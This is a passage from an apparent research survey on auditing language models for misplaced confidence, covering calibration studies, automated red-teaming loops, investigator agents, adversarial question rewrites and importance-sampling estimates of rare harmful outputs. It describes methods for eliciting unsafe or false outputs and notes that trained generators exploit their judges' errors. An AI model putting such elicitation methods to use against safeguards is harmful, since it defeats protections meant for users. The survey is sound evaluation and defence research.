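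These results show that a model can be badly calibrated on a whole language. Because the researchers chose the languages and balanced the test sets, the results aren't evidence that an auditor can find a badly calibrated slice that nobody has identified. A developer worried about Yoruba can translate a benchmark into it, even if few users write in Yoruba, but can't build a benchmark for a slice nobody has thought of.

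### Base models, assistants and open-ended answers

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose base models because their confidence covers a wider range of values. The models people use have had post-training, which usually makes calibration worse. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU. Post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 points and ECE by 15.8 points. ECE rose from 4.0% to 13.7% for the largest Qwen3 model tested, and from 6.2% to 42.1% for the smallest Gemma 3 model.

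They also showed each model the same answer twice, once as its own and once as the user's. Depending on how they asked for the model's confidence, it averaged 16 to 27 points higher when the answer appeared to be the model's own. Benchmark scoring is one likely cause of overconfidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite Kalai and colleagues (2025), who observed that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which rewards confident guessing.

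An open-ended answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of its exact words isn't a good measure of confidence. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) instead sample many answers to a question, group those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and use the largest group's share of the samples as the model's confidence. By this measure, base models that replied in a word or a sentence were well calibrated on four datasets. Assistants were not reliably calibrated, and neither were base models that reasoned step by step first.

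Their explanation starts from the training loss. If a base model puts 70% on its top answers but is right 60% of the time, shifting some probability to other answers would reduce the loss, so training should already have made that change. The change requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer, which is difficult if the answer depends on a long chain of reasoning. This argument gives little reason to expect calibration on a rare slice of questions, because correcting the confidence on 1 in 10,000 questions would hardly change the loss.

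### When stated confidence is nearly constant

Some assistants state almost the same confidence every time. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven small models 524 trivia questions and found that, on average, the models stated a confidence of 95% or more for 91.7% of their answers.

*Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, August 2026) audited the language model that Apple lets developers use on its devices. On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100. Its AUROC, the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, was 0.471, slightly below the 0.5 expected from random confidence scores. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 70 points, which implies that only about 29% of its answers were right, although strict matching against reference answers may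 have rejected some good ones. Three other small models had AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52, so Apple's model isn't unusual in this respect.

An auditor can't learn much from a model's confidence if every answer has 99% confidence. The residual is the outcome minus 0.99, so the slice with the most negative average residual is the slice with the lowest accuracy, and a search for misplaced confidence becomes an ordinary search for errors. A threshold meant to select confident errors excludes none, because every error has the same 99% confidence. Rescaling the confidence would only replace 99% with 29% on every answer.

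The auditor therefore needs another signal that varies with the chance of being right. Pandey and colleagues tried 15 features a user could see, such as length, hedging and readability. A classifier using all of them separated confident right answers from confident wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55. They then compared several signals on free-form answers:

| Signal | AUROC, trivia | AUROC, maths problems |
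|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.529 | 0.519 |
| Hedging in the reasoning | 0.543 | 0.590 |
| Length of the response | 0.513 | 0.680 |
| Agreement among five sampled answers | 0.749 | 0.789 |

Only agreement between samples worked on both tasks. On 103 factual questions, withholding answers when the samples disagreed raised accuracy on the answered questions from 43% to 83%. But the system then answered only 28% of the questions, so it gave about 24 right answers instead of 44.

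An auditor with more access to a model can also use its token probabilities or hidden states. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities and 0.51 to 0.68 for stated confidence. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites similar values, 0.6 to 0.8, for simple classifiers trained on small models' hidden states. Apple's interface provides neither token probabilities nor hidden states, so an outside auditor has to sample the model repeatedly.

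The best signal can also change during a conversation. In *Not One Belief* (2026), stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56 on a model's first answers, and token likelihood had an AUROC of about 0.85. After a turn meant to persuade the model, the AUROC rose to 0.73 for stated confidence and fell to 0.63 for token likelihood. The signal that works best on single questions may therefore be the wrong one for an auditor to use in longer conversations.

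Agreement between samples has a more serious weakness in detecting rare, dangerous failures, because a model that gives the same wrong dose in all five samples still looks reliable. Only an oracle that knows the correct dose can expose the error, and only if the auditor asks about that dose.

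## Automated red teaming as a search for confident errors

In automated red teaming, one model writes inputs to make another model fail. The searches described so far mostly chose from existing inputs, but a generated question can cover a case that no dataset contains. If 1 in 10,000 questions concerns paediatric doses, an auditor needs about 400,000 real questions to find 40 about them, while a language model can write 40 in a few minutes.

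Generated questions are not a sample of what users ask, so the error rate on them doesn't measure the error rate in use. They also come without reference answers, so the auditor needs an oracle that can handle new questions.

### The red-teaming loop

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, set out a loop that later systems build on:

1. A generator, which is itself a language model, writes a question.
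2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge decides whether the answer is a failure.
4. The judge's score becomes a reward, and training makes the generator more likely to write questions that earn a high one.

The target was a 280-billion-parameter chatbot from DeepMind, now long obsolete, and a classifier detected its offensive replies. Without training, the generator wrote 500,000 questions, and 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. Reinforcement learning raised that rate above 40%, but the generator had mostly learned to trigger one failure repeatedly. After training, 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in "If you were invisible, what would you do?"

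### Rewarding misplaced confidence

To look for misplaced confidence, the judge has to check whether each answer is correct, and the loop has to record the target's confidence. A prompt can simply ask for it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses a prompt, adapted from the SimpleQA benchmark, that asks for a best guess and a confidence score between 0% and 100%.

It is less obvious how to combine the two. The table shows the average reward that four formulas would give on the earlier questions about drug interactions and doses, and also on a third group of calibrated questions.

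| Reward | Interactions (60% confident, 60% right) | Calibrated questions (90% confident, 90% right) | Doses (99% confident, 90% right) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if wrong | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Confidence if wrong, 0 if right | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 1 if wrong with at least 90% confidence | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Confidence minus outcome | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

Only the last formula, the residual with its sign reversed, singles out the doses. It gives a wrong answer at 99% confidence a score of 0.99 and a right answer at the same confidence a score of −0.01. Multiplying confidence by error would lead the search to the interactions, where the model's confidence is correct.

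The last formula can still fail if the generator returns to questions it has already tried. A calibrated model gets one in ten of its 90%-confidence answers wrong, and a generator that learns which ones can get a reward of 0.90 each time it repeats those questions. Averaging the reward over several new questions of the same kind would prevent this. If the target gives 99% confidence every time, as some of the assistants described earlier nearly do, the formula just rewards finding errors.

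The correctness check must be separate from the target's confidence. According to *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026), models confidently make incorrect claims when a question contains a false premise, and confidence signals alone don't reveal the error. The paper recommends an active check, such as cross-examination by another model or a search of outside sources.

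### Investigator agents

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, start from the failure and work backwards to the prompt. Their investigator is a language model that receives a description of some behaviour and writes prompts likely to produce it. They treat this as a problem of inference. If $x$ is a prompt and $r$ is the target's response, Bayes' rule gives

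$$p(x \mid r) \propto p(x)\,p(r \mid x)$$

The best prompts are plausible as text and likely to produce the response. Suppose prompt A is 100 times as plausible as prompt B, but A produces the response 1% of the time and B 50%. The investigator should write A twice as often as B, because 100 × 0.01 is twice 1 × 0.50.

Computing this distribution exactly would mean considering every possible prompt. Li and colleagues instead train the investigator, $q$, to maximise the average of

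$$\log p(r \mid x) - \beta_1 \log q(x \mid r) + \beta_2 \log p(x)$$

The first term rewards prompts that produce the response, the second rewards variety, and the third rewards fluent text. When both weights are 1, the best possible investigator follows Bayes' rule exactly. Training the investigator takes a lot of compute, but afterwards it can write prompts for a new behaviour without a fresh search.

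The training has three stages:

1. Collect ordinary prompts and the target's responses to them, and train the investigator to predict the prompt from the response. This is easy to set up, because running the target forwards supplies the examples.
2. Have the investigator write several prompts for each response. Compare them in pairs, and train it to prefer the one that makes the response more likely. This method is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).
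3. Repeat stage 2 with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions of the investigator would have written, then combine the versions. The procedure is a form of Frank–Wolfe optimisation.

Stage 3 exists because DPO tends to settle on one trick, such as asking the target to repeat a sentence. In a test on ordinary web text, DPO lowered the entropy of the investigator's prompts from 0.90 to 0.40, meaning the prompts became less varied. Combining four rounds raised the entropy to 1.43, and the best prompts also became more effective.

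To elicit hallucinations, Li and colleagues started with 3,600 false answers from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions. One investigator wrote a response supporting each false answer, and another wrote a prompt to draw out that response. The target was Llama 3.1 8B, a small, older model. One successful prompt asked what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke a bull. The target replied that the cape's movement and colour stimulate the bull's instinct to charge, which partly supports the myth that red angers bulls. This looks like a genuine error because the question contained no false claim.

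The full method elicited 85.2% of the false answers with at least one of 25 prompts, and 93% with at least one of 75. These are not error rates, because a 7.4% chance of success per prompt would be enough to reach 85.2% in 25 tries if every false answer were equally easy to elicit. Most of the success came from stage 1, which reached 81.7% by itself.

Li and colleagues didn't measure the target's confidence, so their results don't show whether it was misplaced. Their search also needs the false answer in advance, so it can find new ways to elicit a known misconception, but not an error that nobody has thought of.

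### Generated goals and rewards for variety

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from OpenAI, describes a method meant to find many different failures. A language model first writes a long list of goals, each with its own criterion for success. A judging model then answers a yes-or-no question based on each criterion, so the researchers don't need to build a new classifier for each goal. In a search for factual errors, one goal might be "get a child's dose wrong", with the criterion "states a dose above the recommended maximum for the child's weight".

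They then train the generator to make several attempts at each goal. It sees its earlier attempts, and from the second attempt on, its reward includes a measure of novelty:

$$1 - \max_{t<T} \text{sim}(x_t, x_T)$$

Here $x_T$ is the new prompt, $x_t$ is an earlier one, and the similarity compares their embeddings. Two prompts with the same goal will share its vocabulary, so Beutel and colleagues remove the part of the embedding that reflects the goal and compare the rest, which they call style. They multiply this reward by the reward for success, so the generator has to do well on both. They also penalise long prompts, because adding arbitrary text is an easy way to make a prompt look original.

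The table shows the results with GPT-4 Turbo as the target and unsafe replies counted as failures. A higher diversity score means the prompts were less alike.

| Generator | Success rate | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Generated goals, one attempt | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Generated goals, several attempts, style reward | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

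The new rewards kept the generator from writing nearly the same prompt every time, though it succeeded somewhat less often. But these success rates were measured with a general filter for unsafe text. The generators met the specific goals only 15% of the time with one attempt and 3% with several, because they had mostly learned to satisfy the filter and ignore the goal. In another experiment, where the goal's own criterion was the only measure of success, the trained generators met it 32% to 42% of the time. A search for factual errors should therefore probably reward only the specific error it is looking for, and not a broader score that is easier to earn.

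Automatic measures of variety can also mislead. Beutel and colleagues found that a rival method had a seemingly high diversity score, although its prompts looked fairly uniform to a human reader.

*ProbeLLM* suggests limiting how much each type of failure can count. If a search finds $n_k$ examples of type $k$, its value could be

$$\sum_k \min(n_k, m)$$

so examples beyond the first $m$ add nothing. The system approximates this by alternating between questions on new topics and small changes to questions the target has already failed. It then groups the failures by topic and type of error. For the five targets with published figures, between 32% and 51% of the failures fitted no group, and the grouping method labels these as noise. Some probably are noise, but a rare slice that the search reached only once would end up there too.

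### Searches for factual errors, and who measured confidence

*ProbeLLM* generates questions with definite answers and establishes the answers with web search and Python code. The error rate on its questions fell from 75% for GPT-3.5 to 29% for GPT-5.2, and the number of failure groups fell from 16 to 5. One of GPT-5.2's groups concerned hyperfine splitting, a detail of a spectroscopy technique, which suggests that a generated search can reach narrow topics. Neither the error rate nor the number of groups measures overconfidence, since GPT-5.2 may have been unsure of the answers it got wrong.

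*SECA* (Liang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to rewarding confident errors. It starts with 347 multiple-choice questions on which every target model gave the correct option the highest probability. One language model rewrites each question, another rejects rewrites that change its meaning, and the search keeps those that lead the target model to give the highest probability to a chosen wrong option. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" becomes "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

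For Llama 3 3B, the share of questions with at least one hallucinated answer in 30 tries rose from 48% with the original wording to 80% with the rewrites. For Qwen 2.5 7B, it rose from 10% to 37%. Repeated attempts again inflate success rates considerably, since an error rate of about 2% per try would be enough to produce the 48% for unchanged questions. The search uses a token probability but doesn't require a confident error, so raising the wrong option's probability from 0.1% to 5% counts as progress.

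The table lists what each search rewarded and whether it used the target's confidence.

| Search | What it rewarded | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Perez and colleagues | Offensive replies | Not measured |
| Beutel and colleagues | Unsafe or off-task replies | Not measured |
| Li and colleagues | Replies that match a chosen behaviour, such as a false claim | Not measured |
| Song and colleagues | Wrong answers | Not measured |
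| *ProbeLLM* | Wrong answers | Not measured |
| Liang and colleagues | Probability of a wrong option | Token probability, not compared with accuracy |

The DeepMind and OpenAI systems thus measured only bad behaviour. Other work has measured confidence without searching for inputs. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) asked models from four families how confident they were, and found that they reported higher confidence in fabrications than in correct answers. The AUROC was between 0.28 and 0.36, so when a fabrication was compared with a correct answer, the fabrication had the higher confidence roughly two-thirds of the time. A search that rewards misplaced confidence should find many such errors in models like these.

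*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) asked AI agents to estimate whether completed coding work was correct. Telling them to look for bugs first reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for a GPT agent and from 0.37 to 0.24 for a Claude agent. An auditor should therefore ask for confidence the same way users or software will, because otherwise the gap it measures between confidence and accuracy may differ from the one they encounter.

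### Mistakes by the judge

A search that maximises a judge's score will find the judge's mistakes as well as the target's. Human reviewers of *ProbeLLM*'s questions rated 93.6% of the reference answers correct. Suppose a target is 99% confident and 99% accurate. If the other 6.4% of reference answers cause right answers to be marked wrong, the target's measured accuracy will be about 93%, and it will look overconfident by six points. About six in seven of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the reference answers. The problem gets worse as models improve, because these mistakes then make up a larger share of the apparent errors.

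Human reviewers don't always check whether an answer is true. Song and colleagues had five students review 1,000 generated questions, and every question passed. The students checked whether the Wikipedia paragraph behind each question supported the answer, so an answer that repeated a Wikipedia error would also have passed.

The rewrites in *SECA* have a similar problem. The paper reports that none of them changed the question's meaning, but this was checked by the same model that had filtered the rewrites. When two people reviewed a sample of the model's decisions, one disagreed with 23% of its approvals and the other with 32%. Some of the apparent hallucinations may therefore be reasonable answers to a different question.

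Training against a judge also rewards the generator for exploiting the judge's errors. Li and colleagues report some instances of this, and Beutel and colleagues call it an open problem. A version of *SECA* for open-ended answers, in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), selects the rewrite that a hallucination judge scores highest, so it is directly exposed to this risk. Perez and colleagues recommend confirming the judge's findings with other classifiers or people. That removes false alarms but can't recover failures that the judge missed. For factual questions, the findings should be checked against a source that the search never used, such as a pharmacist or a published dosing table.

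### Inputs that no user would send

A prompt can elicit false text by inviting the model to write fiction. Li and colleagues, for example, tried to elicit the claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires. Their investigator wrote a dramatic first-person account of someone who had just been bitten, and the model continued the story. Li and colleagues present this as a hallucination, but a model that continues a story isn't necessarily wrong about the facts.

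Liang and colleagues object more generally that investigator agents often change the original question, so we should expect a different answer. This objection is good if the aim is to test whether rewording alone causes an error, but it matters less if the new question is realistic and the answer is false, as in the bullfighting example. Liang and colleagues' own rewrites are generally longer and more varied in wording than the originals, so even a question that keeps its meaning may not resemble what users type.

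Li and colleagues' fluency term doesn't solve this, because it measures how plausible a prompt is to a language model, not how often people send it. An auditor could ask people who know the setting whether a prompt is realistic, or rewrite it in the style of real questions and retest it.

### From one prompt to a slice

Suppose the search finds a question about a child's paracetamol dose that the target answers wrongly with 90% confidence. One such error doesn't show that the target's confidence is systematically too high on similar questions. A group of similar failures doesn't show it either, because the group excludes the questions the target got right. *ProbeLLM*'s groups averaged 11 to 14 failures for the four models with published sizes, and accuracy within each group is zero by construction.

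Several methods do part of this. *ProbeLLM* compares failures at the edge of a group with the most similar questions that the target answered correctly, which helps describe where the failures stop. Song and colleagues generate 25 questions, including rewordings, for each Wikipedia paragraph and look for paragraphs with an error rate above 50%. *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025) proposes a possible weakness, writes new questions to test it, and summarises the results as types of task. But it filters the questions for difficulty, so accuracy on the remaining questions may be lower than accuracy on the whole type.

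An auditor could test for a slice as follows:

1. Describe the suspected slice in words, such as "doses of common medicines for children under five", before seeing any new answers.
2. Have a generator that can't see the target's answers write fresh questions that fit the description. Vary the medicine, age and weight as well as the wording, since 40 rewordings of one question test only one fact.
3. Remove duplicates and questions without a clear answer, but keep the easy ones.
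4. Ask the target for an answer and its confidence, and get the correct answers from an independent oracle.
5. Leave out the original prompt, and compare average confidence with accuracy.

A calibrated model that answers 40 questions at 90% confidence should make about four errors. Five errors from the target would be little evidence of a problem, since a calibrated model would make at least that many 37% of the time. If the target makes 16, its accuracy is 60%, its average residual is −0.30, and its standardized discovery ratio is 4. A calibrated model would do that badly less than once in a million tries if the errors are independent. Running the same test on adult doses would show whether the problem is specific to children.

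This check makes rare slices practical to test, because it needs 40 labels instead of 400,000 random inputs. But the slice has to come from a person or an earlier search. The result also applies only to the kind of question the generator writes. If it writes textbook questions while parents describe symptoms and half-remembered measurements, accuracy in use could be quite different.

### When one example is enough

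People who use red teaming can reply that a developer doesn't always need a slice. If a model confidently recommends ten times the safe dose for a child, that answer needs correcting however many parents would have received it. Perez and colleagues present their method as a way to find harmful behaviour before it affects users. They recommend examining small groups of failures because a failure that is rare among generated questions may be more common in use.

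I find this convincing when the harm is severe and the question is realistic, though a fix based on one prompt may not correct the model's answers to similar prompts. In *ProbeLLM*'s training experiment, two models trained on a mix of questions they had failed and questions they had answered correctly. Their performance on error-prone questions improved up to about 150 to 200 examples and then fell slightly, possibly because the training concentrated on narrow patterns. Their performance on ordinary benchmarks stayed stable. A single answer that recommends an overdose can justify correcting that answer and testing similar questions, but lowering the model's confidence on all paediatric questions would require evidence that it is wrong on them more often than its confidence implies.

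## Estimating how often rare failures occur

Finding a failure doesn't show how often users will encounter it, because that depends on how often they ask questions that trigger it. The overall failure rate also includes failures that the search never looked for. Randomly sampling real questions would measure the rate directly, but it takes far too many labels when failures are rare.

### Importance sampling

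Importance sampling is the standard way around this. The auditor samples mostly where failures are likely, then weights each result by how probable that input was in real use. If $p(x)$ is the probability of input $x$ in real use and $q(x)$ is its probability under the auditor's sampling scheme, the estimated failure rate from $n$ inputs is

$$\hat P = \frac1n\sum_{i}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,\text{fail}(x_i)$$

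where $\text{fail}(x_i)$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is right on average as long as the scheme gives every input that can fail some chance of selection.

For example, suppose 1 in 10,000 real questions concerns paediatric doses, and the model makes confident errors on 60% of those and on nothing else. The true rate is 6 in 100,000, so 1,000 random questions would probably contain no error at all. The auditor instead takes half of its 1,000 questions from the slice:

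| | Paediatric doses | Everything else |
|---|---|---|
| Share of real use | 0.0001 | 0.9999 |
| Share of the audit | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Weight of each question | 0.0002 | 2.0 |
| Confident errors | 300 of 500 | 0 of 500 |
| Contribution to the estimate | 300 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.00006 | 0 |

The estimate is correct, with a standard error of about 4%. Random sampling would need about 12 million labels to be as precise.

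The weights can also make the estimate unreliable. A single error among the other 500 questions would add 200 in 100,000 to the estimate, 33 times as much as all 300 paediatric errors together. If the model also makes confident errors on 1 in 10,000 of the other questions, the true rate is 16 in 100,000. About 95% of audits this size would find none of those errors and report about 6 in 100,000, which is too low. The other 5% would report more than 200 in 100,000, which brings the average over many audits up to the true rate.

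### A learned failure predictor

To sample where failures are likely, the auditor needs a rough estimate of where they occur. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) learned this estimate from weaker versions of the system they were testing. They tested two simulated agents, one that drives a car and one that keeps a humanoid body standing. The input is a starting condition (the shape of the track or the body's initial pose), and a failure is hitting a wall or falling over.

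The median humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after about 300,000 episodes of training. A predictor trained only on the finished agent's falls would have had almost no examples, so Uesato and colleagues used existing records from early in training, when the agent fell much more often. They trained a network on these records to predict the chance of failure from the starting condition and the stage of training. To search for a failure, they drew many starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

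They also used the predictor for importance sampling. The table gives the number of episodes each task needs for a reliable estimate, meaning one that falls within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95% of the time.

| | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| First failure, random testing (median agent) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, learned predictor (median agent) | 5 | 33 |
| Median saving | 198 times | 3,100 times |
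| Reliable estimate, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Reliable estimate, learned predictor | 750 | 15,000 |
| Saving | 14 times | 34 times |

Estimating the humanoid's failure rate took hundreds of times as many episodes as finding one failure, because a search can stop at the first failure, while an estimate has to include every kind in the right proportion. The estimator therefore concentrates less on the riskiest starting conditions than the search does. It samples conditions in proportion to their real frequency multiplied by the square root of their predicted risk, which minimises the estimate's variance if the predictions are right. If two conditions are equally common, one with a predicted risk of 1% is sampled a tenth as often as one where failure is predicted to be certain, rather than a hundredth as often, as it would be if sampling were proportional to the risk itself.

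Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Under random testing, 36 never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked. The learned estimator picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one random testing picked.

The search and the estimate depend only on the relative risks the predictor assigns, so overestimating every risk by the same factor changes neither. But the predictor may miss kinds of failure that the weaker agents didn't have. Suppose early driving agents crash only on sharp bends, while the finished agent also crashes on long straights. The predictor assigns straights a low risk, so the search rarely tries them. The estimator samples them so rarely that most audits contain no such crash, and the estimate is usually too low, as in the dose example. The auditor can't detect the problem from an audit with no such crash, because an agent that never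 crashes on straights would produce the same data.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and describe some protection. A predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, and the one they used for the humanoid also raises its estimate for conditions unlike any in its training data. An auditor can also run random testing alongside, which at most doubles the amount of testing but only catches relatively common failures. In their two domains, the estimates approached the true failure rates, measured with 5 million and 20 million random episodes. However, one humanoid agent passed every starting condition it had failed during training but could still fail on others.

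### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) extended the problem to language models, in a setting so small that it is now mainly of historical interest. The models had one, two or four layers, and the inputs were strings of random tokens from eight distributions, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish word fragments. The task was to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top choice, for tokens with true rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Wu and Hilton measured the true rates with 4.3 billion random inputs and allowed each estimator 65,536 calls to the model.

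The importance samplers used gradients to shift the inputs towards tokens that raise the target's score. Activation extrapolation instead estimates the failure rate without searching for a failing input. Its best version splits the model's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts, treats them as independent, and combines every first part with every second part, which turns $n$ samples into $n^2$ synthetic ones. Importance sampling was more accurate than activation extrapolation, and both beat random sampling.

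*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) returned to this benchmark and found that, for the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no failing input and returned an estimate of zero. The original scoring had reduced the effect of these zeros by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true rates, which a real auditor wouldn't have. Extrapolation instead gave overestimates, and these were largest for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but extrapolation scored better when the scoring penalized underestimates heavily. A penalty of that kind seems right to me for dangerous failures, since a developer could easily mistake an estimate of zero for evidence of safety.

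Wu and Hilton also point out that any red-teaming method can become an estimator if the auditor can compute the weights. For the investigator agents described earlier, the auditor can calculate how likely the generator was to write each prompt, because the generator is a language model. But the weights also require the probability that a real user would send exactly that prompt, which nobody knows. Weighting whole categories of question, as in the dose example, requires only each category's share of real use, but then the generated questions in a category have to resemble the ones users ask.

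Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, avoid the problem by fixing the prompt and estimating how often the model's random responses to it are harmful. They create an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations, and sample responses from that version. They then weight each response by the original model's probability of writing it divided by the unsafe version's, so both probabilities come from models.

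Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it wrote its single most likely response to each. When it wrote 10,000 random responses, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. Importance sampling matched the estimates from those large samples with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Angell and colleagues also estimated hallucination rates on 20 leading questions, using another language model as the judge. This experiment comes closest to studying confident errors, although they didn't measure the model's confidence.

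Their results also show that the rate for one prompt can be a poor guide to the rate for another, even when both make the same request. They had a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes reworded 25 times. The highest estimate among the rewordings for the model Phi-4 was 19%, compared with about 1 in a million for the original wording.

Other researchers build the sampler differently. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's weights to make the failure common, and tests this on more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model but repeatedly shifts the sampling budget to partial responses that look more likely to end in the failure.

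### Forecasting from the worst queries so far

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from failures that testing hasn't yet produced. They start from a query's elicitation probability, the chance that a random response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that looks safe when tried once may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and a larger set of queries will usually contain some with higher probabilities.

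The forecast rests on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$ and assume that, among the highest scores,

$$\log(\text{share of queries scoring above } \psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the evaluation set and extend it. In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks $-\log p$ for the worst query by a constant factor. Here is an invented example in which the factor is two-thirds:

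| The worst query in | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | Forecast |

For the main test, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote queries asking for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000, for two Claude models and their base versions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve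 to all the scores.

Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model to compute. In a smaller and more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were right about whether the worst query's elicitation probability would exceed 50% in 75% of cases.

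They assume that later queries come from the same distribution as the evaluation queries, and they didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour. Even without such a change, the forecast can miss a rare kind of query. A random set of 1,000 queries has only about a 10% chance of including a kind that makes up 1 in 10,000. If the set includes none, the line is fitted only to other kinds of queries, and extending it gives no information about the missing kind.

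In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic. They defined risk as the probability that a response begins with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven language models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest risk among 2,050 others, and the forecast was about 60 times too low. That forecast extrapolated by less than one order of magnitude, so a forecast over three orders needs more support than a good fit to ten points.

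Fine-tuning the model so that its worst cases follow the line cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and about 60 in two artificial settings.

### RareTrap

Importance sampling needs a good guess about where failures are. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that instead moves towards severe behaviour in stages and tracks the probability at each stage. RareTrap needs only the target's responses.

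1. Draw 200 random numbers and convert them by a fixed rule into a prompt of 40 tokens. The rule uses the token embeddings of a chosen model, often a small separate one, called the surrogate.
2. Send 1,000 such prompts to the target and score how severe each response is, for example by its length.
3. Keep the most severe 10%. Make small random changes to their numbers to get new prompts, and reject any change that takes the response below the cut-off. Continue until there are 1,000 prompts again.
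4. Repeat step 3 until at least 10% of the responses reach the target severity, then multiply the shares from all the stages.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the target severity was a response of 20,000 tokens. The cut-offs were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5% of the last group reached the target. The estimated probability is therefore 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. The estimate required 3,700 responses, and the same number of random prompts would have produced about one response that long.

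Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models for overlong and repetitive responses, and tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 for overlong ones. With the same surrogate, the open-weight models' estimated rates of overlong responses ranged from 0.13% for Nemotron 3.5 Lightning to 100% for Phi-4-reasoning. GPT-5.4's estimated rate at its highest reasoning effort was 1.3%. In four settings where they also sampled at random, the average estimate from five RareTrap runs fell within the 95% interval from random sampling. They don't claim the same accuracy for much rarer events.

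These rates are precise, but they apply to prompts that nobody sends, made of strings of tokens that need not form a sentence. Anthropic's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rates also depend on the surrogate, because changing it changes the prompts. For one Nemotron model, the rate fell from 54.5% to 0.9% when the surrogate changed. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the results as a controlled comparison between models, not as rates in deployment.

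### PosteriorBench

Several of these estimators depend on a sampler that produces the rare behaviour often, but in the forms the original model would produce. In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark for such samplers. They drew a billion short responses from a small model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, with 50 million for each of 20 real user prompts. They used simple text rules to identify seven behaviours, including profanity, Chinese characters and mentions of goblins. Each of the 21 tasks pairs a prompt with a behaviour that occurs at a rate between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 responses.

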